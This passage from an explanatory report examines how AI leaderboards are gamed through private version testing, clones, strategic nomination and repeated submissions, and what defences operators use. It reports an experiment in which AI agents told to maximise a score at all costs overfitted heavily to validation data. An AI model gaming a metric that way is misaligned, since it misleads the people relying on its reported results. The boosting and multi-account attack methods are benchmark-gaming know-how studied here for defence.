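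The identity filter uses a language model to find conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal what it is. These conversations account for less than 4% of votes. The filter does little to stop a voter who recognises a model from its answer to an ordinary question.

The change to video voting removes a weakness that the text leaderboard didn't have. Arena used to collect video votes on Discord, a chat service, where people could vote on videos that someone else had requested. Arena revealed the models' names after two votes and ignored later votes, so a group couldn't all vote on the same comparison, but its members could still vote on many comparisons without writing any prompts. Now each voter has to write a prompt and wait for the videos.

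In May 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary single-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. The change wasn't mainly a security measure, but it should help. It brings in many more votes from people who came to use a chatbot rather than to influence a ranking, so a campaign has more honest votes to outweigh.

Those votes were also biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model the user had been chatting with. Arena added terms to its Bradley–Terry calculation to correct for both biases. It could do this because it knew which votes they affected, but false votes from an unknown attacker aren't marked as such.

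It is difficult to judge how well Arena checks its voters. Arena describes the September 2025 filter as removing people who vote arbitrarily, which suggests that it may mainly target careless voting. Arena doesn't explain in the changelog what counts as unusual or how many votes the filter removes, or state in its current evaluation policy whether people must log in to vote. Keeping the details secret makes sense because attackers could use them to avoid detection. When Arena applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings hardly changed. There may have been few false votes left to find, or the filters may have missed votes that attackers had carefully disguised.

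## What happens when one developer enters many versions of a model?

A developer can rise on Arena without any false votes by entering several versions of a model and publicising the one with the luckiest score. Arena usually knows which company is behind each entry, so its main task is to decide how many versions each company may enter and which of their scores to publish.

### Why the best of 27 looks too good

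A model's score depends partly on luck because it comes from a limited number of votes. The standard error measures how large the effect of luck typically is. If a model has 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of its win rate is about 1.6 percentage points. Near an even match, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 points on Arena's scale, so the standard error of the score is about 11 points.

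Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good versions, each gets 1,000 votes, and luck affects each score independently. Each version has about a 2% chance of scoring at least 22 points (two standard errors) too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 46%. On average, the highest-scoring version scores 22 points above its true strength, about three times the gap between Arena's top two text models in November 2026.

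The average inflation of the best score depends on the number of versions and the votes for each:

| Equally good versions | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 5 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

The first few extra versions help most. Going from one version to five adds 13 points at 1,000 votes each, while going from 27 to 50 adds only 3.

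The inflation comes entirely from votes cast before the developer chose a version. Later votes are as likely to underrate the model as to overrate it. If Arena combined the winner's 1,000 early votes with 9,000 new ones, the average inflation would fall from 22 points to about 2. If it discarded the early votes, the average inflation would be zero.

Real versions of a model are rarely equally good, though. A developer who picks the highest scorer will often pick a version that people do prefer, and that part of the gain remains as new votes come in.

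### Meta's 27 private versions

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how much developers were testing in private. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena. They began after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than competitors' models. When they asked Arena about this in November 2024, they learned that some developers were testing several unreleased versions at once.

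From January to March 2025, the team sampled comparisons on the live site and found 27 unreleased models from Meta and ten from Google. All of Meta's appeared in March, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images, for a total of 43. The researchers found no unreleased models from academic labs. Developers could see the scores privately and didn't have to publish them.

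The same researchers ran the experiment with identical copies mentioned earlier. The two copies of a small Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had an uncertainty range of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of 10 or 11 points. Two identical copies would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 isn't surprising.

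The team also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. A 38-point gap is harder to explain by luck, so one version was probably better at winning votes. Cohere's tests hadn't shown this difference, and a developer without access to private testing might easily have released the lower-scoring version.

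Private versions also give a developer more data. Arena sends each user's prompt to two competing models, and a developer running its own model can keep a copy. Cohere received 5.9% of prompts when it had one version on the site and 19.4% when it had three. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them.

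Old prompts are useful because people ask similar things from month to month. In the researchers' data, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To test how much this data helps, the team trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with a language model judging its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B, an older Meta model. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the one with 30% won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the version with no Arena data did slightly better than the other two. The Arena data seems to have made the model better at Arena-style questions without making it more capable in general.

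### The Llama 4 that people voted for

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a version called Maverick ranked second on Arena. But people had voted on an "experimental" version, not the one Meta had released for download. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Arena, then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. The experimental version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. Arena can adjust its scores for length and formatting. This adjustment moved the experimental version from second to fifth, which suggests that presentation explained only part of its success. Luck in choosing among 27 versions might account for a few of the 30 places between the two models, but the main problem was that Meta had entered a different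 model from the one it released.

Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, and Arena's rules at the time didn't specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". As he left the company, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

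This was the easiest problem in this section to fix. Arena now addresses it by requiring the tested and released models to be identical, and anyone can compare the two after release.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena disputed most of Singh and colleagues' findings. This table sets their main charges beside the answers in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*:

| Charge | LMArena's answer |
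|---|---|
| A few large companies could test many private versions | Any developer could, if there was capacity. Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI |
| The policy was unstated | LMArena had published it in March 2024 |
| Choosing the best version can add about 100 points | The researchers' simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and new votes shrink it |
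| Identical copies got different scores | Their uncertainty ranges overlapped, so this was ordinary noise |
| Open models get little of the data | They get 40.9% if you include models such as Llama and Gemma |
| Training on Arena data can improve results by 112% | That was on a fixed test with a language model as judge, not on Arena |
| Arena shows some companies' models much more often | It shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users prefer this |

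LMArena's estimate of the gain is closer to the truth. The simple calculation above gives 14 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, close to LMArena's 11. Luck alone could produce a gain of 100 points only if each version had very few votes. Singh and colleagues also describe their own simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

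*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, argues that the simulation failed to separate luck from real differences between versions. If some versions are better, a developer who finds the best one has earned the higher score. LMArena's reply says, "A good benchmark should help people find the best model."

But 11 points could still have decided first place in November 2026. A model can also be the best at winning Arena votes and at nothing else, as Llama 4 and the training experiment both suggest. Even a deserved gain is unfair if only some developers know how to get it. LMArena promised in the same reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer could test several versions, so the existing policy presumably hadn't made this clear.

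The disagreement about open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues give a share of 8.9% for fully open-source models, whose makers publish more than the finished model, and 29.7% for models that are only open-weight. Together these add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%.

LMArena is right that ArenaHard can't show how many points a developer would gain on Arena. But the ArenaHard result is still reasonable evidence that the data helps, because LMArena's own team designed ArenaHard to predict Arena's rankings. On Arena's scale, moving from a 23.5% to a 49.9% win rate would be worth about 200 points. If a tenth of that gain carried over to real voters, training on the data would help about as much as picking the luckiest of 27 versions.

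### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues recommended five changes. By April 2026, Arena had adopted one of them in full:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Developers see private scores first and can withdraw unreleased models. They can't stop the test of a public one |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, with no fixed limit |
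| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such rule |
| Choose comparisons that reduce uncertainty, without favouring large companies | Public models usually appear equally often, but Arena may show new and leading ones more |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena's most useful change, which wasn't on the list, is its 2026 policy on models that a developer tested anonymously before release. Arena marks the score of any such model as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes". In its 2025 reply, LMArena had promised to call a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

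This deals with luck without anyone having to count the private versions. But the policy doesn't define "enough" or specify whether the early votes still count afterwards. If the winner of 27 versions had 3,000 early votes and 2,000 new ones, and Arena counted them all equally, about 8 of the original 13 points of inflation would remain. A developer can also announce a preliminary first place on launch day, when most of the publicity happens, and few people will check again a month later.

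Private testing is now a large part of Arena's work. LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models in *Celebrating Community Impact*. If it banned private testing completely, many developers would probably stop cooperating. Voters would also lose early access to new models, which is one reason to use the site.

### Luck on fixed tests

Entering extra versions of a model gives a developer less chance of a lucky score on a fixed-test leaderboard than on Arena, because every version answers the same questions. Two identical copies that always give the same answers get the same score, so the developer gains nothing from the second. On Arena, even identical copies can score differently because they face different prompts and voters.

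Trying several slightly different versions has an effect somewhere between trying one version and trying the same number of independent ones. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how large a lead a model needs before you can be confident that its developer has beaten a rival. If the developer secretly tried 27 related versions, the model needs as large a lead as if the developer had tried between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the versions are.

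That similarity is easy to overestimate. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained, the versions' results had a correlation of about 0.9 across all the questions in two tests, but their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The overall score gave both tests equal weight, although one had 1,319 questions and the other had 14,042. The shorter test caused about 91% of the random variation in the score, and the versions agreed much less on it. A developer with many versions therefore had more chances to be lucky than a correlation of 0.9 would give it.

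Yang and Chen also checked 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a fixed-test ranking, where one developer's model was just above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the higher-ranked developer had tried only one version. Hidden versions therefore hardly matter for most neighbouring models, because their order was already very uncertain.

Luck also tends to raise the leader's score even if every developer enters only once. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 software engineering tasks. Two of the benchmark's 173 entries tied for first with 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, ranked the models on those alone, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. After scaling the result to the full test, they estimated that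 the leaders' scores were 0.9 percentage points too high.

The record on this test rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in the top group and recommend publishing such groups alongside the ranks. Their correction can account only for models on the leaderboard, so it would miss any versions that a developer tested but never published.

### Copies that everyone can see

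Publishing every score, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would let readers see how many versions a developer had tried, but the extra versions would still help the developer. Hays and colleagues studied a setting where every model is public and every voter is honest, and found that developers still benefit from entering clones.

They call the main reason the lottery ticket effect. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies, there are 14 equally good models and the developer owns five of them, so its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. With 20 copies it would be 69%. In general, with n developers and k copies from one of them, that developer's chance is

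k / (k + n − 1)

Clones also change which opponents other models face, which can help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes on each pair. A clone is then worthwhile for any model that has a real but uncertain chance of coming first on some leaderboard the developer cares about, such as the overall ranking or a ranking of only cheap or open-weight models.

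The researchers simulated Arena using its published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. On some leaderboards, adding one clone raised certain models by seven places or more. The gains were largest on specialised rankings, such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. Models in crowded parts of the ranking gained the most, while the very best and very worst gained little. Counting places understates the incentive to clone a model near the top, because moving from second to first is a gain of only one place but brings most of the publicity.

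### Making developers pick their winner in advance

Entering clones of a model helps because the developer can wait to see which one scores highest by luck. Hays and colleagues propose a method called You-Rank-We-Rank to prevent this. Each developer ranks its own models, and the operator then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models ranked above it.

For example, suppose a developer enters five copies of a model:

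| Developer's ranking | Score from votes | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,492 | 1,492 |
| 2 | 1,511 | 1,492 |
| 3 | 1,503 | 1,492 |
| 4 | 1,488 | 1,488 |
| 5 | 1,497 | 1,488 |

Without the correction, the developer could advertise the second copy's score of 1,511. The correction ensures that the developer's best score is always that of the copy it ranked first. The developer can't predict which of five identical copies will score highest by chance, so entering the other four gives it no advantage.

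The method also works when the operator doesn't know which models are copies. Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and votes, a developer who enters each distinct model once could gain almost nothing by doing anything else. The upper limit on that gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes on each pair, so four times as many votes would halve it. Some gain remains possible because extra copies still change which opponents each model faces.

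If developers rank their models correctly, the correction can't increase the largest error in the scores. In the simulations, clones gave almost no advantage on average, though a few models still gained up to two places. The corrected rankings were closer to the true order than those from Arena's usual method, even when developers made a moderate number of mistakes ranking their models.

These results depend on votes following the Bradley–Terry formula, every pair getting the same number of votes, and developers entering all their models at the start. Real leaderboards run continuously, so a developer could enter one copy at a time, wait for its score, and rank each new copy above the previous ones. An unlucky new copy would drag down the rest, but a developer who could withdraw it could keep trying until one did well. To prevent this, the operator would have to stop developers from changing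 their rankings or removing models at will.

Under this method, an honest mistake can also lower a developer's scores. If Google had ranked Gemini 4 Argon above Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, Carbon would have lost its 7-point lead and dropped to Argon's score. The damage would be much worse if a developer ranked a new model first and that model did badly, because all the developer's older models would drop to the new model's score.

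Hays and colleagues suggest ignoring the developer's ranking whenever two models' uncertainty ranges don't overlap. A clearly weak model would then no longer pull down the same developer's better models. Developers who are unsure of the right order could also test their models privately first. This would do no harm as long as the public score used only new votes.

Developers may also have reasons to rank their models dishonestly. Suppose a company has a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one, and only the open-weight model has a chance of winning its category. Ranking the closed model first could lower the open-weight one's position, so the company might put the open-weight model first. Applying the correction separately within each category removes this incentive, but the two models could then appear in different orders in different categories, which would confuse readers.

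### Adding copies of someone else's model

A developer can also benefit from extra copies of a rival's model. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic nomination. It works because models do better against some opponents than others in ways that a single Bradley–Terry score can't capture.

Suppose there are four models, and each pair gets the same number of votes:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
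|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 45% | 80% | 50% | 58% |
| B wins | 55% | – | 60% | 75% | 63% |

B has the higher average win rate, so it ranks above A. If somebody enters a second copy of C, A's average rises to 64% and B's falls slightly, to 62.5%. A now ranks above B, although no voter has changed their mind.

The researchers tested this on the same 55 models as their voting attacks. For each model, they found the rival whose copies would help it most and added as many as ten copies of that rival. One model rose from 19th to fourth, though most gains were between one and seven places. When the researchers also added prompts that favoured the model, the largest rise was 45 places.

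These results probably exaggerate the danger to Arena's main leaderboard. Ten copies among 55 models change the competition much more than ten among 427. The simulated copies also repeated the original model's results exactly, including any lucky ones, while a real copy would have to win its own votes. Arena would also have to accept the copies, and it might question ten submissions of the same model.

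You-Rank-We-Rank wouldn't stop this, because the added copies don't need high scores to be useful. Fleisig and colleagues' own defence, the version of Nauru's voting rule described earlier, cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. It would therefore prevent the largest jumps without making small ones any harder.

### Limiting each developer

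Limiting how many models each developer can enter is much like limiting how much each user can contribute to a trend. In the Instagram example, counting one post per account still let the spammer contribute 400 posts from 400 accounts. A limit per developer should work better, because it is much harder to create 400 convincing AI companies than 400 accounts. Developers also want credit for their models, so they have little reason to enter them under another name. The limit is weaker for open-weight models, since anyone can download one, change it slightly and submit it as their own.

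The limit would have to be very low to remove the benefit of luck. With 1,000 votes each, the best of three equally good versions scores about 9 points too high on average, which is more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of three versions at a time, but this also leaves the total unlimited. A developer could test 27 versions in nine batches, and might do better than by testing them all at once, because it could learn from each batch before preparing the next.

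Limiting each developer to one model would eliminate the problem but exclude many legitimate models. Companies release models of different sizes and speeds, and new versions every few months. Users want to compare them all, so the operator would have to allow different models while rejecting near copies.

Telling these apart is harder than finding near-duplicate posts. Twitter could compare the text of two posts directly, but Arena can usually see only a closed model's answers. The same model can answer a question differently each time, so Arena would have to compare many answers. A developer could also disguise a copy by changing its instructions or training it a little more.

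Arena would also have to decide how different two versions need to be to count as separate models. It couldn't rely on names, because the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 had almost the same name but scored 49 points apart, and two models with unrelated names might be nearly identical. An operator can avoid this judgement with rules that treat copies and new versions alike, such as counting only votes cast after release for private tests and using You-Rank-We-Rank for public entries.

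## How can a leaderboard limit what developers learn from repeated attempts?

In 2015 a team at the Chinese technology company Baidu announced a record-low error rate of 4.58% on ImageNet, a yearly competition in recognising objects in photos. Google had reached 4.8% and Microsoft 4.94%, according to The Register (2015). ImageNet kept its test answers secret and let each team check its work against them twice a week. Baidu's team used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in a period when the limit allowed about 48, including more than 40 times in five days, according to a statement from ImageNet (2015).

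The organisers told the team that its results weren't comparable with anyone else's and asked it to stay out of the competition for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu later fired the scientist it held responsible, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*.

Luck alone probably didn't give Baidu its lead. On a test with 100,000 photos, the luckiest of 200 independent and equally good entries would have an error rate about 0.18 percentage points too low. Baidu led Google by 0.22 points, and its entries were probably similar to one another, which would make the effect of luck smaller. But ImageNet's organisers pointed out that a team with extra attempts can also use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further, so the hidden test set gradually becomes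 part of the training.

### How scores give away the answers

The simplest way to extract answers from a score is to change one answer and resubmit. If the score goes up, the new answer is right. On a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, about 1,000 submissions would reveal every answer.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a quicker method, which they call a boosting attack:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
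2. Keep the sets that score above 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set of answers is right only slightly more often than chance, but these small advantages add up when hundreds of sets are combined. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) tried a version of this on 1,000 questions and raised the score from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions. By the same arithmetic, 200 submissions would raise it to about 64%. The method would still score 50% on new questions.

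With k submissions and n questions, the attack can inflate a score by an amount proportional to √(k/n). If Baidu had kept to 48 submissions instead of 200, its maximum gain from the attack would have been about half as large.

AI developers usually can't submit a list of answers, because the operator runs the model on questions the developer never sees. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes an attack that still works and needs only the scores. The attacker combines two existing models, using a random rule to decide which one answers each prompt, and submits thousands of these combinations. The final entry sends each prompt to the model that most of the successful rules would choose.

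An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) created 20,000 examples with random labels, so that nothing could predict the labels better than chance. They used half for training and held out the other half for checking. Their simulated analyst kept only the features that were related to the labels in the same direction in both halves, then picked the 500 that seemed most useful in the training data. The resulting model appeared to be over 63% accurate on both halves, but its true accuracy was 50%.

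### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is to give developers a new score only when they have clearly improved. For each developer, the operator chooses a step, such as 0.01, and does the following with every submission:

1. Calculate its score on the hidden test set.
2. If the score beats the developer's displayed best by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and display it.
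3. Otherwise, keep displaying the old best.

Suppose a developer's displayed best is 0.800 and the step is 0.01:

| Actual score | Score to beat | Score displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.806 | 0.810 | 0.800 |
| 0.794 | 0.810 | 0.800 |
| 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.800 |
| 0.813 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 0.818 | 0.820 | 0.810 |
| 0.827 | 0.820 | 0.830 |

The developer can't tell that the third submission was better than the second, so small changes no longer reveal individual answers. The boosting attack also has far fewer scores to use, because each new record makes the next one harder to set. Of 1,000 random submissions, only about seven would set a record on average, even without a minimum step. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 4,000 questions, it badly inflated an ordinary leaderboard's scores, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce.

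They also proved a limit on the error. With a suitable step, the displayed best score is very likely to differ from the developer's true best by no more than an amount proportional to

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions, k, has little effect on this limit because it appears only inside a logarithm. On a test with 10,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the limit by about 10%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the same increase could make the inflation from a boosting attack ten times as large.

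The proof holds however developers choose their submissions, but it assumes that the questions are a random sample of the tasks the leaderboard is meant to represent and that each developer has only one account. The guarantee does not cover contamination.

The guarantee is also weak for tests of realistic size. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, even the best choice of step in the full formula guarantees only that the displayed score is within about 16 percentage points of the true score, with 95% confidence. This is a worst case, and known attacks do much less damage. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) get a more useful guarantee by telling the developer only whether each submission is a new best, and stopping after 50 submissions or seven improvements. With 5,000 questions, the final best score is then within 4.7 points of the true score.

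Zheng showed that an operator can simplify the Ladder by just rounding each developer's best score, but the rounding has to be coarse. Blum and Hardt proposed another version that displays almost exact scores and uses a statistical test to decide whether an improvement counts. Zheng beat it by swapping two answers at a time. This worked because two nearly identical submissions differ on so few questions that even a tiny gain passes the test.

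Coarse scores also hide real progress. If scores were reported in steps of one point, some of the small improvements that set records on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would have appeared as ties. Readers would lose little, since differences this small may be luck, but a developer who had just taken first place would probably object.

### Checking against held-out data

The Ladder tracks only a developer's best score. Dwork and colleagues wanted to check any number of models against the same held-out data, including ones that weren't the best so far. Their method, Thresholdout, compares a model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out accuracy with a small random error added. Each answer of the second kind uses up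 part of a fixed budget, and the held-out data is retired when the budget runs out.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04 prevented the false result. It can answer a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal a large disagreement. The Ladder works for a similar reason, since most submissions don't produce a new score.

The budget matters because random error alone is a poor defence. If an operator added a fresh random error of about one point to every score, a developer could submit the same model 100 times and average the results, reducing the error to about 0.1 points. Rounding doesn't have this weakness, because a model whose answers don't change gets the same rounded score every time.

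### How much overfitting happens in practice?

Unlike the deliberate attackers above, ordinary competitors for years distorted leaderboard scores far less than theory allowed. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests. Kaggle splits each test into a public part, which produces scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winners. If competitors had been learning the public answers, their public scores should have been higher than their private ones.

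Public scores mostly weren't inflated by overfitting. In the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was usually within two percentage points, and the private score was about as likely to be the higher one. Five contests had larger gaps, but their test sets were very small or their public and private parts weren't comparable. The top 10% of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, typically worth less than one percentage point. One contest received more than 35,000 submissions without any large effect.

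One explanation is that competitors mainly care whether they have beaten their previous best, so they behave as if they were using the Ladder. Another, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that models tend to be alike, so submitting another one reveals less than a new set of random answers would. The tests were also large. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples, far more than many AI leaderboards have today. For example, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 developers had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks from ARC, a set of visual puzzles for AI.

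More recent research suggests that the ranking suffers most when only some developers tune their models to the test. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 small models. For each type of model, they picked the best of 30 settings, using either separate data or the test itself. Using the test raised average scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points on one image test and by up to 2.8 points on a language test. When every type did this, only two pairs of near-tied neighbours swapped places. When one did it and its rivals didn't, 18 of the 40 entries overtook at least one rival. Baidu's extra submissions likewise meant that it was tuning to the test when its rivals weren't.

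Today's leaderboards also give developers more information than a single score. Many show separate results for coding, maths, reasoning and so on, and a submission that isn't the best overall may still be the best for somebody who cares mostly about maths. Allouah and Duchi proved that this can undo much of the Ladder's protection, because many more submissions now count as improvements. They then ran their attack on saved results from four AI leaderboards, counting how often it produced a "false winner", an entry that came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones:

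| Leaderboard | Only new overall records shown | Category scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61% | 100% |

The attacker saw category scores only for submissions that no earlier submission had matched or beaten in every category. The attack took 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, which an operator would probably notice. On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than half a point cut false winners to 8% with overall scores and 67% with category scores. Allouah and Duchi don't know how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

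AI agents that do machine learning research could make it easy to submit thousands of attempts. Bertran and colleagues gave Claude agents eight machine learning tasks and found that agents told only whether they had improved did as well as those that saw full scores. So hiding the numbers needn't slow down honest work. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise their score at all costs, the agents overfitted heavily. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents hadn't seen. Because these agents had the data itself, the experiment tells us more about how agents may behave when told to pursue a score at all costs than about how much they could learn from scores alone.

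### Caps, final tests and verification

Limiting how often teams can submit is the easiest defence to run. Kaggle relied mainly on this limit in 2015, since it rounded scores only to the fifth decimal place, which was much too fine to stop a boosting attack. The limit slows down learning, but developers can still collect many scores from a leaderboard that stays open for years.

A separate final test is a stronger defence. Kaggle gives competitors all the test questions without the answers, doesn't reveal which ones count towards the public score, and publishes private scores only after the contest closes. A competitor who has learned the public answers gains nothing on the private questions. In Blum and Hardt's test of the boosting attack, the final submission scored about 50% on the 8,000 questions that the leaderboard hadn't used.

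The ARC Prize, a competition based on the puzzles mentioned above, works similarly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 120 "semi-private" tasks produce the scores during the competition and another 120 private tasks decide the final result. Under ARC Prize's rules for the 2026 competition, entrants had to publish their code before receiving official private scores, and their programs ran without internet access. Publishing the code lets others check whether a winning method is a real improvement or a collection of tricks for particular puzzles.

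A permanent leaderboard has no closing date, so it can't hold back a final test until submissions end. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, instead divides its 1,670 questions into a hidden test, a public practice set and a reserve of 672 questions that will replace the hidden test if it leaks. ARC Prize releases a new version of its puzzles roughly once a year.

NitiBench+ and ARC Prize also compare public and hidden scores. A model that does much better on NitiBench+'s practice questions than on its hidden ones has probably trained on the practice questions. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize accepts new scores from outside submissions only if the public and semi-private results agree to within 3 percentage points for ARC-AGI-2, and 10 or 15 points for the other versions. The 3-point limit may reject honest work. A system that can solve 85% of such puzzles would score more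 than 3 points above or below that on 120 tasks about a third of the time, by luck alone. The check also can't detect a developer who has learned both sets equally well, so ARC Prize watches for the gap between the two scores narrowing over time.

ARC Prize chooses which models to test for its main leaderboard and runs the tests itself. It tells companies that its evaluations are "not a development tool" and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback. If it finds that a developer has targeted its hidden tasks, it can remove the results, announce the removal, and ban the developer permanently.

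### Reddit's blurred vote counts

Social platforms also limit how often an account can act and what its owner can learn from the result. Reddit, where users vote posts up or down, has long "fuzzed" its vote counts by displaying slightly altered numbers. This makes it harder for vote manipulators to see whether their votes are working. The Ladder similarly hides whether a small change to a model has helped. The altered scores that researchers proposed for Arena are instead meant to expose attackers who copy them.

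Reddit's experience suggests that blurring scores can damage trust if it goes too far. Its calculations sometimes lowered scores so much that posts seemed to be under attack from mass downvoting, according to *Reddit upvote downvote scoring system recalculation* (2016). In December 2016 Reddit changed the calculations to give more accurate scores, keeping only slight fuzzing. When Reddit removed separate counts of upvotes and downvotes, a moderator quoted by The Daily Dot complained of losing a useful way to spot spam. Bitcoin Magazine reported that Reddit's measures against cheating also made it harder for outside researchers to analyse cheating.

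Rounded scores on an AI leaderboard should cause fewer complaints than Reddit's inexact counts did, because the operator can announce the size of the rounding step. Readers would then know how far a displayed score of 0.83 could be from the exact score, which Reddit's users couldn't tell about a count.

### One developer with many accounts

Submission caps and limited feedback both fail if one developer can secretly use many accounts. With 30 accounts, a developer could make 60 submissions a week under ImageNet's cap of two, more than Baidu made in its busiest five days. On Reddit, slight fuzzing can hide the effect of one extra vote, but someone who votes from 200 accounts will probably see the count move. Reddit's *Disrupting Communities* therefore bans using multiple accounts to manipulate votes.

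The Ladder has the same weakness, because each new account has no previous best and so gets a score for its first submission. Zheng calculated that the limit on the Ladder's error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so 30 accounts would roughly triple the limit. The Ladder would offer no protection against a developer who used a new account for every submission, because they would see every score.

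In another of Zheng's attacks, a developer with just two accounts can eventually get every question right without seeing a score, provided the leaderboard shows exact ranks. The developer submits random answers from the first account, then changes one answer and submits from the second. The higher-ranked account has the better answer, so the developer keeps that version, changes another answer and submits it from the lower-ranked account. Rounding scores prevents this by leaving the two accounts tied.

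Blum and Hardt suggest a version of the Ladder that works without identifying who owns each account. The operator keeps a best score for each place on the leaderboard instead of for each developer, and a new submission has to beat one of those scores by the full step to take that place. So a developer can't start over by opening another account. But honest newcomers also have to beat the existing scores, so a small lab whose model isn't clearly better than one already on the leaderboard would learn very little from submitting it.

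## What can be done when a genuine submission scores well without the ability?

A trending list measures how much people post about a topic, so once the operator has removed fake accounts and repeated posts, nothing more needs checking. If a million people really do post about a football match, the match is popular. When a leaderboard scores a model on 500 programming tasks, most readers care about the score only as evidence of how well the model will program for them. A developer can therefore enter one model once, under its own name, and get a score that is accurate for those tasks but misleads readers about how well the model will do on their own work.

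Methods such as CopyCatch and SynchroTrap cannot detect this case, because there is only one account with one entry. The operator has to find out how the model got its answers.

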